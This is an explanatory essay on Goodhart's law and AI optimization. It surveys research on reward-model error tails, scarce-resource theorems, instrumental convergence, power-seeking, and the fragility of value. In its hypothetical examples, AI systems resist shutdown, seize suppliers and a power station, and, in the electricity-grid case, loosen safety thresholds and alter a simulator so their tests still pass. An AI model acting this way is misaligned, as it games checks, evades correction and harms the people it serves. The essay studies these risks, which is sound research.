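Kwa and colleagues tested whether the scores of real reward models have heavy tails. They gave 30,000 random token strings to two models, a smaller one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. They also had Starling score 16,000 texts written by a language model. The smaller model's scores and Starling's scores for the written texts roughly followed bell curves, but Starling's scores for the random strings were ambiguous. A gradient-guided search for high-scoring text found no sign of a heavy tail. Its best text scored 2.24, compared with an average of about 0.33 for ordinary output, so producing it one time in a hundred would raise the average reward by only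 about 0.02.

These results suggest light-tailed errors, but they don't measure errors directly, since a score combines the true value and the error. The search also covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts. Moreover, earlier experiments had found that strong optimization against a reward model lowers true quality, which shouldn't happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors do depend on the true value.

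Gui and colleagues found evidence of such dependence. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 responses to each question. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of responses were at least as accurate as the average response. The other six combinations all involved code generation. With three of the reward models, the highest-scoring of 32 programs was correct less often than one picked at random, by between 8 and 17 percentage points. Independent errors can't make the highest-scoring program less likely to be correct than a random one, so these models' errors must have favoured wrong programs.

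### How dependence changes which cases go wrong

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that the goal and the error are independent, and studied two cases. In the case they call benign, the goal and the error are jointly normal, and the goal varies more than the error. The goal then keeps rising with the score, even if the goal and the error are correlated. Among the options above a very high threshold, the correlation between score and goal shrinks towards zero, but those options are still excellent.

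It is benign only because of the condition on how much the goal varies. Suppose the goal has a variance of 1, the error has a variance of 4, and their covariance is −1.5, so the error tends to be high when the goal is low. The goal then falls by a quarter of a point on average for every extra point of score. The score and the goal are negatively correlated, so the formula for the correlated shift applies with a negative ρ.

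In the other case, the goal has a light tail, the error has a heavy one, and large errors are more common when the goal is low. As the score threshold rises, the average goal falls toward its lowest possible value, whereas it would return to its baseline if the error were independent of the goal. Under independence, a heavier error tail makes matters worse, but in this example a lighter one seems to make the average goal fall faster. At a threshold of 10, the average goal is about 0.01 with one error tail and 0.001 with a lighter one.

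The reversal comes partly from comparing equal thresholds. A lighter tail makes a score of 10 rarer, so reaching it takes stronger selection. If we compare equal fractions of the options, the average goal value among the top thousandth is about 0.001 with either tail, provided the errors there are large enough to dominate the score. So the example shows that dependence can make selection harmful rather than merely useless, but not that light tails are more dangerous at a given strength of selection.

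Dependent errors can do damage without any heavy tails. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat selection as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose both kinds of answer have bell-curve scores, and right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more. With few answers to choose from, the higher average matters most and selection helps. With many, the wider spread matters most, and the winner is eventually almost always wrong. Yano and colleagues estimate that the best wrong answer catches up at around

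n = exp( (difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) )

If right answers have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5, this number is about 7. If the wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.25 instead, it is about 3,000. A small change in the spread, which would be hard to notice in ordinary data, greatly changes how much selection is safe.

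### Zero correlation with strong dependence in the tails

A correlation of zero between the score and an unscored dimension doesn't rule out a large shift in that dimension. Correlation summarizes the whole base distribution and can miss a relationship that appears only among the highest-scoring plans. Half the time, the best of 10,000 plans comes from the top 0.007 percent of that distribution by score.

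Suppose injuries are high both in plans with very low output, where neglected machines break down, and in plans with very high output, where machines run too fast. If injuries rise with the square of output's distance from its average, the correlation between injuries and output is zero. Yet the plan with the highest output out of 10,000 would have an injury rate about ten standard deviations above average.

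The relationship between output and injuries can also come from a small share of plans, such as those that skip furnace maintenance. Suppose one plan in a thousand skips it, which raises that plan's output by four standard deviations and its injuries by five, and that output and injuries are otherwise unrelated. The correlation across all plans is only 0.02. If output and injuries were jointly normal, we would expect the highest-output plan among 10,000 to have injuries only 0.08 standard deviations above average. But here there is about a 99 percent chance that the highest-output plan skips maintenance, so we should expect its injuries to be about five standard deviations above average. A slight opposite tendency among the other plans could bring the correlation down to exactly zero with little effect on which plan has the highest output.

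Errors in a score can behave in the same way. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the true value follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Options with a true value between −1 and 1 receive an error with a standard deviation of 2, and all other options receive none. The error averages zero at every true value, so it is uncorrelated with the true value, and its tail is light. Among a million options, the best has a true value of about 4.9 and the same score, but roughly 6,000 mediocre ones score higher. As selection strengthens, the winner's average true value tends to 1, not to 0 as Kwa and colleagues say, because a higher true value still helps within the mediocre group. If the error were independent of the true value and had a light tail, that average would instead rise without limit.

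Ordinary data may not reveal this kind of dependence. Gui and colleagues prove that if two score functions differ only in how they treat the top fraction δ of options, the expected results of picking the best of n can differ by at most about nδ times the range of possible values. Engineers who compare injuries and output in a thousand plans would therefore probably miss a relationship that exists only in the top millionth, even though it could determine how many injuries the best of a million plans would cause. To detect it, they would have to pick the best of a million plans several times and count the injuries expected from each winner.

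## Arguments that selection pushes toward harm, and their critics

The engineers can learn how injuries vary with output by drawing more plans. Nobody can run that test on AI systems that don't exist yet, so people who worry about them rely on general arguments for the correlation premise. These arguments start from different assumptions and predict extremes on different dimensions.

### Scarce resources

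Furnaces and corridors compete for floor space, so if the company scores only output, an optimizer has a reason to take space from the corridors. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) built a general model of this trade-off in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*.

In the model, a state of the world has L attributes, each with a lowest possible value, or floor. A state is feasible if C ≤ 0, where C is a continuous cost function that rises with every attribute. People's true utility also rises with every attribute, but the AI system maximizes a proxy utility that rises with only some of them and ignores the rest.

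Their first theorem says that if the optimization settles on a final state, every ignored attribute is at its floor there. The proof is short:

1. Suppose that the final state has the highest feasible proxy utility, but some ignored attribute is above its floor.
2. Lower that attribute slightly. The proxy utility stays the same because the proxy ignores it, but the cost falls below zero.
3. Because the cost is continuous, there is now room to raise one of the attributes in the proxy by a small amount.
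4. The new state is feasible and has a higher proxy utility, which contradicts step 1.

The theorem is stronger than Russell's statement about unconstrained variables because all the ignored attributes go to an extreme, and it is always the low one. The direction follows from the assumptions that people want more of each attribute and that each attribute uses up something the optimizer needs. The proof doesn't apply to wall colour, which uses nothing the furnaces need, or to rest breaks if rested workers make more bottles.

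Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, and true utility is the sum of the four. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers choose revenue plus engagement as the proxy. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero, and that the system starts with high diversity and well-being. Optimization could then go through these stages:

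| Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy utility | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| 3.7 | 3.7 | 6 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6.5 | 6.5 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 13 | 18.6 |
| 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

True utility rises at first, partly because the system has spare capacity, and peaks when all four attributes are equal. The last step raises the proxy by 1.1 and lowers true utility by 4.4. But if the system had started with 2 on every attribute, for a true utility of 8, the same final state would have been a large improvement. The theorem specifies where the ignored attributes end up, but it doesn't imply that people are worse off there.

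A second theorem gives a condition under which the damage has no limit. The condition is that, for any level of true utility, the set of states that reach it within the resource limits, setting aside the floors on attributes, is *compact*. This roughly means that going far enough in any direction either exhausts the resources or drops true utility below that level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that the condition holds exactly when optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes true utility down to any given level, provided that the floor of an attribute the proxy omits is low enough. Under some technical assumptions, diminishing returns are enough for compactness.

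### When neglect makes things worse

The conclusion depends heavily on the proviso about floors, as an example from Neth shows. True utility is the sum of happiness, x, and beauty, y. Neither can fall below zero, and resources limit them to 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Maximizing happiness alone leads to 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. That total of 4.25 is a loss for a world that started with 3 of each, but a small gain for one that started with 2 of each.

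Now suppose that beauty could fall to −10 instead of stopping at zero. This would free up only enough resources to raise happiness by another 0.07, but maximising a proxy that ignores beauty would still push it that low, and the total would drop to about −5.7.

Neth concludes that compactness is too weak a condition, because it holds in this example even when maximizing the proxy improves on the starting state. It is also too strong, because it rules out any utility function with a worst possible level. We could convert the sum of happiness and beauty to a scale from 0 to 1 without changing how the states rank. Maximizing happiness would then lead to the same lopsided state, but compactness would fail.

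He proposes two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds when at least one ignored feature is above its floor in every feasible state with the highest true utility. Maximizing the proxy then can't produce the best state, because it puts all the ignored features at their floors. *Actual Balance* holds when some ignored feature is above its floor now and every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than the present one. Maximizing the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than they started. In the example, Actual Balance holds for a world that starts with 3 of each feature, but not for one that starts with 2.

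Actual Balance guarantees harm, but harm can also occur without it. In the recommender example, Actual Balance fails because if either diversity or well-being fell to zero, the other three attributes could total 17.3, more than the starting total of 16. Optimizing the proxy still lowers true utility to 14.1 because it removes both diversity and well-being. Harm follows if the present state is better than every state with *all* the ignored features at their floors.

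Neth's conditions are more plausible than compactness, and they need less precise assumptions about value, since Actual Balance only requires a ranking of states. But they also assume the harm, by requiring that some neglected feature matters so much that nothing could make up for losing it. Whether this is true depends on the feature. It clearly is for breathable air in a factory, and probably isn't for canteen seats. Neth also stresses that the results concern the long run and don't establish how soon true utility starts to fall.

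Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the same model to support two remedies. They show that if the system holds constant every attribute the proxy leaves out, and the proxy values the rest as people do, gains in the proxy are real gains. People can also keep replacing the proxy as the world changes. Neth objects that both remedies require knowledge that people lack, which is why they used a proxy in the first place. He prefers to stop optimizing when things seem to be getting worse, though people may notice the damage late or misjudge its cause.

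### Values that are hard to pull apart

The theorems assume that an optimizer can vary each attribute separately within its resource limits. Some AI safety researchers reject this assumption. They argue that many things people value rise and fall together across the states that are easy to reach, and that the more of these things an objective includes, the harder it is to improve them while damaging the rest. One reason is that an optimizer chooses actions, not states. If the engineers can adjust only belt speed and shift length, then a hundred features of the factory depend on two settings and can't vary independently.

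Suppose plans have budgets of 50 to 100 million dollars and spend 40 to 60 percent of the money on machines and the rest on safety. If output depends only on spending on machines, the highest-output plan has the largest budget and spends 60 million on machines and 40 million on safety. An average plan spends 37.5 million on safety, so selecting for output slightly increases safety spending, even though money spent on machines can't be spent on safety. But if the system can also consider plans that spend any share of their budget on machines, the highest-output plan spends all 100 million on machines and nothing on safety.

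The objectors concede this point. They think that, at any given level of ability, an imperfect objective still works well if its errors are small enough. A more capable system can reach stranger states, in which the things people value no longer occur together, so the margin for error shrinks. The outcome then depends on whether methods of teaching values to AI systems improve faster than this margin shrinks, which the objectors regard as an open empirical question.

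One reply is that there are more ways for this race to go badly than well, so the burden of proof lies with optimists. But the number of ways means little without some idea of how likely each one is. Another reply is that an optimizer doesn't have to push neglected variables to their worst values. It will move them to easily reached values that help the score, and these can be bad enough. This reply fits the correlation premise better than the theorem does, because a shift can be harmful well short of the worst value. Another criticism is that the model assumes unavoidable trade-offs from the start, so it can't show how common they are.

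In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) suggest that strong optimization does active harm when the gap between what developers want and what training rewards has a heavy tail compared with the true goal. They think a heavy tail is likely in general-purpose AI because the gap can grow along any of the many dimensions that the objective leaves unconstrained. But a large number of dimensions doesn't produce a heavy tail. If errors on a thousand independent dimensions all have light tails, their sum has a light tail too. Even a heavy-tailed error makes selection useless rather than harmful if it is independent of the true value. They make a stronger, more cautious argument that developers should limit optimization because nobody can write down the true goal, so nobody can calculate in advance where further optimization would start to do damage.

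### A modest target

The company might hope to avoid extremes by asking for an ordinary output of 40,000 bottles a day instead of the highest possible output. If v is daily output in thousands, it could give the system the score −(v − 40)². But machines break down and deliveries arrive late, so v varies from day to day. If m is its average, then v − 40 is the sum of v − m and m − 40. Squaring this sum and averaging over days gives the expected score:

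−variance of v − (m − 40)²

The cross term vanishes because v − m averages zero. An ordinary plan can make the second term zero by producing 40,000 bottles on average. After that, the system can raise the score only by reducing the variance.

Suppose an ordinary plan has a standard deviation of 3,000 bottles, for an expected score of −9. A plan with backup generators and a large stock of spare parts might cut the standard deviation to 1,000 and raise the score to −1. If the system bought every supplier, took over the local power station and kept out anyone who might interrupt production, the standard deviation might fall to 100, raising the score to −0.01. Average output is ordinary in all three cases, but the system has moved the variability of output to a very unusual value.

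Variance is a scored dimension in the formula, even if the company thought it was asking only for an average. The spare parts and the power station are unscored, and they become extreme only if they are effective at steadying production. Some of these means are harmless, and the danger comes from the ones that involve control over other people. The formula isn't enough to predict which ones a system would use.

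The incentive also weakens as variance falls. After the system installs the generators, it can gain at most one more point, so a modest penalty for taking over other people's property could outweigh the benefit. But a system that maximizes the score alone has no such penalty and will pursue even a tiny gain, like Yudkowsky's agent that keeps raising the probability that the cauldron is full.

### Resources and control

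Resources and control would serve many goals besides steady production. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that an AI system with almost any goal would have reason to survive, keep its present goals, improve itself and acquire resources. This thesis, called *instrumental convergence*, predicts high values on a few particular dimensions, such as the amount of energy, money or computing power that the system controls. Such high values would be dangerous if the system took what people need or prevented them from correcting it.

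Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the idea a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). In their model, an agent moves between a finite number of states, and a reward function says how much each state is worth. They define the power of a state s as

((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward in s, V*(s) is the total reward the agent can collect from s onward if it acts as well as possible, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with earlier ones. E is an average over the reward functions the agent might have. A state is therefore powerful if an agent starting there could do well under many different goals.

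A simple case shows why most reward functions favour keeping options open. Suppose an agent must settle permanently in one of ten states, one of which is being switched off, and only its long-run reward matters. For any ten different rewards, being switched off gets the highest one in only a tenth of the possible ways to assign them to the states, so the best plan avoids it in the other nine tenths.

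The general theorem compares two actions, where the possibilities after the first include a copy of those after the second once the states are relabeled. Whenever a reward function makes the second action better, swapping the rewards of matching states makes the first one better, so the first action is best for at least as many reward assignments as the second. The theorem also requires that the agent can't reach the states that follow either action without taking that action, so it doesn't cover choices that the agent can easily reverse. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), notes that the result comes from symmetries in the environment, not from attributing human motives to machines.

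The theorem predicts a high value on one dimension, the range of future options. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the step from "useful" to "catastrophic" is missing. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. To show that AI systems would disempower humanity, one must show both that they would want power and that they would care too little about the consequences to hold back. The theorem doesn't establish this. It suggests that an agent will avoid being switched off, but an agent whose goal is to benefit people or save the whales would have the same reason to stay on.

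He also questions the method of counting reward functions. Designers could replace the switched-off state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things, such as counting sheep. In the case with ten states, a Dreamland of a hundred states would contain the highest reward in about 92 percent of the assignments. If the counting argument is right, designers can make most agents harmless by offering them Dreamland. But if a sensible agent would treat all the Dreamland states as much the same, counting states is the wrong way to predict its behaviour. As with recording water use in a hundred units, the count depends on how someone divides up the possibilities.

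Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on the rewards it has, so counting the other ways of assigning rewards matters only if training could easily have produced one of them. But training a system to make bottles doesn't assign rewards to states at random.

The last two objections seriously weaken the theorem as a prediction about real systems, but the informal argument still holds in a narrower form. For a particular goal, we often don't need to count anything. A system rewarded for each bottle gets no reward after it is switched off, and as Russell says, a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. A system that plans ahead and has such a goal has some reason to resist being switched off. How far it would go depends on what else it values and what it can do.

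Thorstad is also sceptical that training will produce systems that value too little besides their main goal. He asked GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that a system can interpret a badly stated goal as people intended, but it is weak evidence about how a system would act after long training on a score that rewards ignoring those intentions.

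### Randomly chosen desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants for the sake of argument that we know nothing about a superintelligent agent's desires, and asks what it would probably do. He treats the value it places on each possible outcome as an independent random draw. The draws all have the same average and are equally likely to fall above or below it. He also assumes that the agent can care about how it reaches an outcome, so different acts never have exactly the same outcomes.

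For any two acts, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either one. With three or more acts, some can be more likely than others to be best. If the outcomes' values follow bell curves with the same standard deviation, the act that leaves the least to chance is the most likely to be best. This is because an act that might lead to any of several outcomes averages their values, which makes extremes less likely. For example, suppose one act has a guaranteed outcome and each of two others has four equally likely outcomes. The agent chooses the first act with a probability of about 40 percent and each of the others with a probability of about 30 percent.

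Gallow predicts a mild tendency to choose predictable acts. With three acts, each has at least a 25 percent chance of being chosen. A predictable act is more likely to be the best one and, for the same reason, more likely to be the worst. For decisions in several stages, he finds a tendency to keep present desires and to make choices that leave more choices for later. But he finds no general tendency towards survival, resources, technology or self-improvement. There are more plans that gain power, which makes choosing one more likely, but their results are less predictable, which makes it less likely. Gallow says he doesn't know which effect would be stronger in a given decision.

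He distinguishes the value of having something from the value of pursuing it. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he isn't trying to become one, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. An agent that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and collect resources on the way.

These results count against the claim that nearly any goal leads to a takeover. But Gallow doesn't claim that training produces random desires, so his probabilities aren't forecasts for real systems. Developers train AI systems on demanding tasks, many of which take more resources than fetching milk.

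Other philosophers question the thesis itself. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require goal preservation, one of the tendencies Gallow accepts. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Nathaniel Sharadin points out that the argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and criticizes two existing kinds of account.

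### Rewarding the steps instead of the goal

An objective can also go wrong by including too much. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study what happens when a reward function assigns value to the steps toward a goal as well as to the goal itself. For example, if someone chooses vegetables over ice cream for their health, an AI assistant that infers they love vegetables has mistaken a means for an end.

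Their main example has three states. An agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0. From there it can try to move to an intermediate state with a reward of −1, where it can either stay or go on to the goal, which has a large reward and sends it back to the common state. Suppose the goal is worth 100 and each attempt to leave the common state succeeds 1 percent of the time. A full cycle then takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step.

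Suppose the proxy gives the intermediate state a reward of 2 instead of −1 and is otherwise correct. Under the proxy, going through the cycle earns an average of 1 per step, but staying in the intermediate state earns 2. The agent therefore stays there permanently and earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible average. With these numbers, any proxy reward above about 1 for the intermediate state has this effect, even though the goal is worth 100.

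Marklund and colleagues proved that even slight mixing of this kind leads to the worst result if the goal is valuable enough and the common state is hard enough to leave. They measure the mixing by how far the proxy moves from each state's reward towards its *value*, which includes the rewards that can follow. They also proved that a common way of learning rewards from people's choices can replace the reward with the value entirely. This happens if people compare single steps and judge each one by where it leads, while the method assumes they are judging only the step.

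The extreme dimension is the time spent on an intermediate step. The effect requires a valuable goal that the agent can't reach often, and a useful but unrewarding step that it can repeat or prolong. The theorem covers only the three-state example, but researchers have seen something similar in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. An agent had to use a ladder to reach a key. Its reward function, learned from people, also rewarded it for getting close to the key, and it stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely.

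The same mechanism could make an agent avoid being switched off, even if its designers want it to shut down and it has no general drive to survive. If the learned reward is also given for steps towards shutdown, the agent can earn more by repeating those steps than by shutting down.

### How much a designer would have to specify

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a designer must tell a very capable system to make it safe. They consider objectives that judge only outcomes, and assume the system learns everything about its environment and then finds the best policy for a fixed proxy.

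Marklund and colleagues compare two kinds of ignorance. A robot controlled by a random neural network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximizes a randomly chosen reward function will rearrange the world to suit that function, and the result will probably be terrible for people. They define a catastrophe as a result below some threshold between these two baselines.

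Their main theorem gives the least information about the designer's preferences that the proxy must contain if the average result is to reach the threshold. With true rewards on a scale from −1 to 1, the limit is

(1/a) × KL(T, B)

T is the safety threshold. B is a number slightly above the average true reward from optimizing an unrelated objective, to allow for its variation. KL is the divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability T and one that does so with probability B. The number *a* is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. The limit grows as *a* shrinks because the designer writes the objective without using any knowledge of which outcomes will be attainable, so the objective must rank many safe outcomes highly to make sure that one of them is available.

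If T is 0.5, B is 0.01 and *a* is one in a billion, the limit is about 2.3 billion bits. That is less than 300 megabytes, but people supplying it through yes-or-no comparisons, which give at most one bit each, would have to make at least 2.3 billion of them. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be far larger. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes. The formula gives such numbers only if safe outcomes are almost unimaginably rare.

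The theorem assumes that what people like is independent of what is attainable, and that knowing the reward of one outcome doesn't help the system predict the reward of any other. The second assumption is very strong, since a system that learns that people dislike one gas leak can usually guess that they will dislike another. A second version of the theorem therefore groups outcomes that people value equally, and what matters is how attainable each group is as a whole. If a capable system could bring about some outcome in the group "the factory runs and nobody dies" half the time, and no group is easier to attain, the limit in the example falls to about five bits. Marklund and colleagues argue that grouping won't help much, but their conclusion depends heavily on their assumption that outcomes in the same group are either all attainable or all unattainable.

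When a proxy carries almost no information about what people want, a strong optimizer reaches an outcome close to a random pick from everything attainable, and most of those outcomes are bad. The director's random plan is much safer than such a pick, because people wrote or inspired the plans it came from. The theorem doesn't identify a dimension that will be extreme or require the proxy to favour harm.

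They illustrate a more specific danger with an AI agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. The proxy is the number of outages, most of which are protective shutdowns triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces the count, and alters the simulator so that the software still passes its tests. The grid now has fewer small outages but a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. Here the harm does come from a direct link between the score and a harm-relevant dimension, and an engineer could have predicted it.

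A last theorem supports moderation. If some of the best uninformed policies are better than others, some proxy with very little information can still improve on all of them on average, as long as a penalty keeps the system close enough to those policies. The theorem doesn't specify how close that is in practice.

### What each argument needs

| Argument | What it predicts will be extreme | Main conditions |
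|---|---|---|
| Scarce resources | Every neglected attribute that uses shared resources is at its floor | Scarcity, strong optimization, and options in which the attributes can vary separately |
| Modest target | The variability of the target quantity is close to zero | An unpredictable environment, strong optimization, and options for controlling it |
| Instrumental convergence | Future options, resources and control are high | A system that pursues a goal over time, and options for gaining power |
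| Means treated as ends | The time spent on an intermediate step is very long | A reward for a step that the agent can repeat or prolong, and a goal that it can't reach often |
| Too little information | The outcome as a whole, with no particular dimension | Near-perfect optimization over a vast range of outcomes, and preferences that generalize poorly |

The scarcity argument assumes the least about the AI system. If plans gain output by taking space from corridors, the company could sort 10,000 finished plans in a spreadsheet, with no agent involved, and still end up with a narrow corridor. The sample probably won't contain the narrowest possible corridor, so weak selection would make the corridor narrower without reaching the floor value that the theorem describes. Instrumental convergence gives the company little reason to worry about the spreadsheet, since sorting a list doesn't involve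 pursuing a goal. It becomes relevant if the company puts an AI system in charge of the factory, with a budget and the authority to sign contracts. The system could then choose from many more options, including some that no engineer would have put in a plan.

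## Which dimensions matter for harm, and typical compared with what

A critic can argue for alarm from the arithmetic showing that almost every plan is unusual in some respect. People in a factory need many things to be right at once, including breathable air, a sound roof and gas pipes that don't leak. If almost every plan is far from average on something, and many of these things can kill people when they go wrong, perhaps almost every plan is deadly in some respect.

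### The count applied to harm

Suppose people need m conditions to hold, and each fails independently with probability q. All of them then hold with probability (1 − q)^m. If q is 1 percent, that probability is 61 percent for 50 conditions and below 1 percent for 500.

A long list doesn't produce this result without a high enough failure rate:

| Number of conditions | Each holds 99% of the time | Each holds 99.9% of the time | Each holds 99.99% of the time |
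|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% | 95% |
| 5,000 | about 10⁻²² | 0.7% | 61% |

The result depends almost entirely on mq, the expected number of failures. Having ten times as many conditions does not make the result worse if each is a tenth as likely to fail.

Working factories already meet all these conditions together on most days. If 500 independent conditions each failed on 1 percent of days, a day without any failure would occur only about once every five months. If a real factory has a failure on one working day in 250, each condition must hold on at least 99.6 percent of days, however the failures are related. If the failures are also independent, the average condition fails about once in 125,000 days. So independence and a 1 percent failure rate can't both be true of ordinary days, or of plans that differ only slightly from ordinary ones.

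Large departures are different, because safety margins can run out. Suppose that 500 independent measurements follow bell curves, and that each is safe unless it falls more than four standard deviations below average. The next table gives the chance that all 500 stay safe if a new way of choosing plans moves every average towards danger:

| Shift of every measurement, in standard deviations | Chance that all 500 stay safe |
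|---|---|
| 0 | 98% |
| 0.23 | 96% |
| 1 | 51% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

If picking the best of a million random plans shifts all 500 measurements equally, it can shift them by at most the amount in the second row. Shifting every measurement by one standard deviation takes about 250 nats of selection, roughly what a planner can apply by keeping the best of ten drafts at each of 180 stages. But if the score strongly favoured low oxygen, the best of a million plans could use up the whole margin for oxygen and leave the other 499 measurements unchanged.

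The critic's count is therefore right about large shifts towards danger, but it doesn't show that selection will cause them.

### Random plans and random arrangements of matter

The director's random plan came from a base distribution of plans that people might write. We could instead draw at random from all physically possible arrangements of the factory's atoms. Nearly all of these contain no factory, no breathable air and no people. The typical outcome here is lethal. A critic therefore doesn't need to show that an optimizer will choose something atypical, because any choice unrelated to what people need would almost certainly be fatal.

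*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) illustrates the difference with Minecraft, a computer game in which players build things out of blocks. Suppose a player has spent a long time building a city. An AI agent that took random *actions* would hardly damage it. But if each of the billion cells in the game world took one of 440 kinds of content at random, the city would be gone. The probability that a particular wall of 100 blocks would appear anywhere in the world would be about 10⁻²⁵⁵.

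They use the two comparisons to define degrees of catastrophe. The *baseline value* is what people can expect if nobody deploys the agent. The *orthogonal value* is what they can expect if the world follows a very simple random process that is independent of their preferences, such as the random blocks. A result V is catastrophic to degree η, a number between 0 and 1, if

V ≤ η × (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) × (baseline value)

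In a small example with a 48-by-48 grid, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. An agent that achieves a value of 3.9 has undone half of what made the starting situation good, so η is 0.5. A robot that breaks a vase also achieves less than the baseline value, but only slightly less.

Marklund and colleagues give three reasons why the baseline is usually much better than the orthogonal value. People have already improved the world, they continue to improve it, and evolution has adapted their needs to it. Humans evolved to breathe air with the amount of oxygen it contains, for example, although nobody chose that amount. These processes explain why the conditions people need occur together, and none of them applies to a random arrangement of matter.

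The definition doesn't imply that a powerful agent will end up near the orthogonal value. An earlier version used the result of a highly competent agent pursuing a goal unrelated to human preferences. Marklund and colleagues dropped it because it relied on non-obvious facts about what such an agent would achieve. The new definition provides a scale for measuring harm, but showing that selection leads to outcomes near the orthogonal value requires a separate argument.

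### The fragility of value

In 2009 Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile* that a future not shaped by goals inherited in detail from human values would contain almost nothing worthwhile. In one of his examples, a mind with nearly all human values but no dislike of boredom might replay one highly optimized experience until the end of time. Another mind might value the feeling of discovery but not real discoveries, and a third might make discoveries without any conscious experience. Yudkowsky claims that there is more than one value whose omission alone would be this bad, but he doesn't claim this of every value.

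This resembles the count applied to harm, since losing any one of several essential things is enough. *No Easy Eutopia*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term future, also treats the value of a future as the product of many factors. With ten factors at 80 percent of their best level, the product is only 11 percent. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* suggests that with hundreds of factors, the average future might have only 10⁻²⁰ of the value of a nearly ideal one. A little over 200 independent factors averaging 80 percent would give that figure. But a future can fall far short of the ideal without harming people. Similarly, a factory with safe air and dull work may miss most of its potential value without injuring anyone.

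Yudkowsky makes the comparison with possible minds. He writes that the "vast majority of possible expected utility maximizers" would explore only as much as was efficient, then repeat the best option they had found. The essay illustrates its conclusion, but he says the full argument rests on three quarters of his earlier posts on the blog *Overcoming Bias*.

Gyges objects in *Counting Arguments and AI* that the size of this space matters only if developers draw from it at random. Hardly any random chain of amino acids makes a working protein, but the proteins that let people see red and green are about 96 percent alike, so evolution could reach one from the other. Developers similarly start from human data and existing AI systems. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* makes a related point about good futures. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aeroplanes are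 common because engineers aim for them.

These replies refute the argument from counting alone, much as the safety record of working factories refutes the 99 percent figure, but they don't show that small errors in a system's values are safe. Gyges accepts that things could go very wrong if researchers misjudged how far a step had taken them. Yudkowsky's examples concern minds with almost all human values, so critics of the random-draw assumption still have to explain why such minds would turn out well.

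### A single misjudged state

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) asked how strict a test must be to exclude the worst near misses. In their simplest model, the world has a finite number of possible states, and people and an AI system each give every state a value from 0 to 1. Researchers deploy the system only if its values differ from people's on at most a share β of the states. As the system's power grows, the outcome becomes ever more likely to be one of the states it values most. The system's values are *catastrophic* if this always drives the outcome's value to people down to the lowest value they give any state.

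Suppose people value some states more than others but consider none perfect. Cross and colleagues proved that a catastrophic system can pass the test whenever β permits even one disagreement. They take the state people like least, raise the system's value for it to 1, and leave every other value unchanged. A sufficiently powerful system will then bring about that state.

Their example is a railway junction where a system controls two switches:

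| Setting | Value to people | Value to the system |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The system agrees with people about three of the four settings, but it prefers the crash. Twenty switches have more than a million settings, so a system with this flaw could still agree with people on 99.9999 percent of them.

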